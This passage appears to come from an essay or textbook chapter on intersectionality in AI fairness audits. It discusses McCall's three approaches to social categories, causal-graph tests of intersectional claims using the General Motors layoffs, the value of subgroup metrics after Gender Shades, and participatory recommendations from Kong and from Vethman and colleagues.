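Scholars of intersectionality disagree among themselves about whether to use categories such as race and gender. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, distinguished three approaches:

| Approach | View of categories | Typical research |
|---|---|---|
| Anticategorical | They are simplifying fictions that help create inequality | Questioning what distinguishes a man from a woman |
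| Intracategorical | They reflect real social relationships but hide variety within groups | Studying one neglected group closely, such as Black women who have experienced domestic violence |
| Intercategorical | They are imperfect, but researchers can use them provisionally | Measuring inequality among many groups at once |

Fairness metrics rely on the intercategorical approach, because an auditor needs to label people and compare the resulting groups. Intersectional audits often run short of data because comparing all groups requires people with every combination of values, whereas a study of middle-class, heterosexual Arab American women requires people with just that one combination. The sociologist McCall used the intercategorical approach and considered all three approaches consistent with feminist research. Comparing subgroups is therefore an established way to study intersectionality,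 though not the only one.

However, McCall's version involves more than most AI audits do. Researchers study how inequalities between groups change over time and differ between places. They also treat the existence of those inequalities as a hypothesis, so they may find that narrow groups hardly differ and that broad ones are good enough. An auditor who tests one model once, using the race and sex columns in a dataset, learns little about any of this.

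Close study of one group can also reveal things that a ranking would hide. McCall gives an example from early research on Black women in the United States. Slavery and white supremacy forced them to work on a par with Black men, so in some respects they were more equal to Black men than white women were to white men. But they were more vulnerable to sexual violence, because white people did not consider them worth protecting as women. A single score for how well society treated each group would obscure both facts by combining them.

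### Testing intersectional claims as causal claims

Kong mainly objects that subgroup metrics ignore causes, but researchers can use statistics to investigate some of those causes too. The philosophers Bright, Malinsky and Thompson argued in 2016 that some characteristic claims about intersectionality concern the causal effects of belonging to several categories at once. Researchers can represent such claims with causal graphs, with arrows from causes to effects, and test them against data.

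The General Motors layoffs make a useful illustration. A simple graph would be:

race and sex → date of hire → layoff

If the graph has no other arrows, race and sex affect layoffs only through the date of hire. Workers hired on the same day should then have the same risk of losing their jobs, whatever their race and sex. If Black women lost their jobs more often than others hired on the same day, the graph would need another arrow directly from race and sex to layoff. General Motors laid off everyone hired after a certain date, which fits the graph without that arrow.

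An auditor would find nothing wrong when comparing only people with equal seniority, and comparing layoff rates by subgroup would reveal a disparity but not its source. The graph points to the company's earlier hiring policy. The intersectional claim is that race affected the date of hire differently for women than for men. Researchers could test this by estimating the effect of race separately for each sex.

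Experiments make such tests easier. Because An and colleagues assigned names to résumés at random, differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain the interaction they found between race and gender. That interaction raised Black women's scores, so intersectional effects can also benefit a group.

The causal reading has limits. Outside an experiment, an unmeasured cause can look like an effect of race or sex. Some scholars doubt that belonging to a demographic category can be a cause. McCall notes that others reject separating categories such as race and gender, so they may not accept a graph that does so. The causal reading also covers only part of intersectionality, because a call for social justice is not a hypothesis that data could confirm.

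### The case for measuring anyway

Measurement can lead to repairs even when the deeper causes remain. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all reduced their error gaps after *Gender Shades*. Kong would call this "weak" fairness, which removes bias from an algorithm after the fact, whereas "strong" fairness uses algorithms to challenge oppression. But weak fairness still helps the people whom the software had been misclassifying. Subgroup figures also give complainants the kind of evidence that the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* lacked.

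Better measurement can also answer some of the objections. In the benefits example, the auditor missed the disparity by examining only the software, not how officials used it. Counting false accusations per honest family per year, instead of per check, would have revealed it.

Researchers who develop these measurements rarely present them as complete. Wang and colleagues call their three sets of recommendations "necessary (albeit not sufficient!)" and accept that quantitative studies treat each group as uniform. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, say that fairness is "not a purely technical construct". Kong, in turn, calls removing bias across subgroups a step forward. Much of the dispute is therefore about priorities and what should be called "intersectionality".

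The stakes are higher when a company uses a good score to certify that its system is free of bias. Vethman and colleagues value *Gender Shades* as a warning about racism and sexism in image software, but note that its authors have urged caution about using such measurements this way.

### What critics propose in practice

Kong wants developers to reconsider what a system is for. Developers of software that predicts reoffending could ask whether to use it to keep people in jail longer or to help them avoid the poverty, violence and addiction that can lead to crime. Kong suggests they discuss this with defendants, prisoners, social workers, judges and others before they build anything.

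Vethman and colleagues collected more detailed advice. They found 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two conferences on AI and ethics, kept the 63 that took a broad view of it, and extracted 206 recommendations. They grouped these into five themes:

- Involve other disciplines before settling the technical details.
- Discuss the team's own position in society and whose views are missing.
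- Give affected communities a share of control, and pay them for their work.
- Analyse who started the project, who benefits and who could be harmed.
- Ask whether AI is suitable at all, and supplement metrics with interviews and other qualitative research.

The researchers discussed drafts of their recommendations with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. Participants valued the recommendations but said that employers and funders might resist them, since some projects receive money specifically to build AI. Some were also afraid of doing the work badly, and one asked how anyone could check so many intersections. The participants had all chosen to attend and worked at the same institute, and the researchers had not yet evaluated the recommendations with activists or people affected by AI. The workshop is therefore evidence that interested specialists find the advice useful, but it doesn't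 show whether following the advice makes systems fairer.

Vethman and colleagues also describe projects that have put some of this into practice. One team worked with activists who monitor feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Data on these killings are often incomplete and out of date. The team and the activists designed datasets and machine learning models to help the activists find and record cases. Another team, studying borrowers in India, found that a technical system for holding lenders accountable didn't suit the borrowers' circumstances. Borrowers may be ashamed to complain alone or fear the consequences, so the researchers proposed collective, anonymous complaints.

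These projects show that participation can change what researchers build or recommend. Vethman and colleagues don't report whether participation improved results for the people concerned. Researchers could test the Indian proposal by comparing how many complaints lenders resolve before and after a collective system opens. They would need results for each subgroup to find out whether the system helps the poorest women as much as better-off men.
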